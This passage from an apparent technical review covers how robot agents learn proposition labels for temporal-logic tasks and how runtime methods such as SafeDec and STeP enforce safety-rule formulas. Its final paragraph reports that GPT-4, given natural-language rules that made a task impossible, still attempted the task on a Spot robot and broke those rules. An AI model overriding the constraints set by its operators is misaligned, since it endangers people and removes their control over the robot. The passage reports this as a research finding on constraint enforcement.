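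One remedy is to learn the labels from examples. Li and colleagues train a classifier on a small set of labelled trajectories. Their agent uses it to compute its own rewards for any new automaton task, though it still has to train on that task. *Vision-TL-Action* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the object coordinates that TeLoGraF needs with camera images. With a simulated robot arm, at least one of 1,024 generated trajectories satisfied the formula on 67% of tasks, compared with 59% when the system received exact coordinates. But during training, a program still has to supply each object's true location in the images.

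Pannacci and colleagues simultaneously train their agent to recognize propositions and to act, using unlabelled images, formulas and rewards. A recognition network estimates the probability of each proposition, and the program uses the most likely one to progress the formula. The policy then takes the remaining formula as input, as in LTL2Action.

To train the recognition network, a program runs the task's automaton on these probabilities. Suppose the robot is in the start state of the coffee task and steps onto an unfamiliar object. The network assigns probability 0.7 to coffee, 0.2 to a plant and 0.1 to the office. The automaton is then in "has coffee" with probability 0.7, "failed" with probability 0.2 and "start" with probability 0.1. Failure here gives a reward of −1. If the actual reward is 0, the object cannot be a plant, and training lowers the probability assigned to a plant.

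In some tasks, swapping two labels never changes the reward, such as when a robot must visit the coffee machine and the mail room in either order. Pannacci and colleagues therefore train on 10,000 formulas, so that a swap that fits one task gives wrong predictions in another.

The table shows average total reward in a Minecraft-like grid and on a plane with coloured zones, where 1 means that every run succeeded.

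| Tasks | Learned labels | True labels | Kuo and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, avoidance | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Grid, longer avoidance | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| Plane, more sequences in parallel | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
| Plane, avoidance | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

Learning the labels reduced performance only slightly in most tests. All three methods failed on the plane's avoidance tasks, even though the recognition network identified over 95% of the propositions there. The agent with the true labels failed too, so recognition was not the main obstacle.

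The method assumes that exactly one proposition is true at a time. A designer can treat each combination as a separate proposition, but ten propositions would then require 1,024 labels. The agent also needs correct rewards during training, and in these experiments the simulator computed them from the true labels. Outside a simulator, someone would still have to judge whether each run succeeded.

### Sentences for tasks, formulas for rules

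An office robot may receive thousands of different errands but have only a few safety rules, which rarely change. Experts could write and check formulas for the rules once, and engineers could build detectors for the few propositions those formulas use. Users could then describe each errand in ordinary language.

Logic-VLA divides its inputs in this way, but its policy is only trained to follow the formula, and it still violated the formula in 18% of flights with formulas seen in training. Other systems apply the formula while the robot acts. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) describes one called SafeDec, which requires no retraining. It changes the probabilities of a robot model's possible actions according to whether they are predicted to satisfy the constraints.

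*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lets the user state a task and its constraints in natural language. The system translates these requirements into formulas, enforces and monitors them during execution, and replans when necessary. It safely completed 80% of 49 task-constraint combinations. On real tabletop tasks, its safe success rate was up to 45 points higher than that of a system without specifications.

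A task and a rule can also contradict each other. Wang and colleagues assume this never happens. Yang and colleagues tested it three times on a Spot robot, with rules that made the task impossible. When the rules were written as sentences, GPT-4 still attempted the task and broke them. When they were written as formulas, the program detected the contradiction and stopped the robot before it broke any rule.
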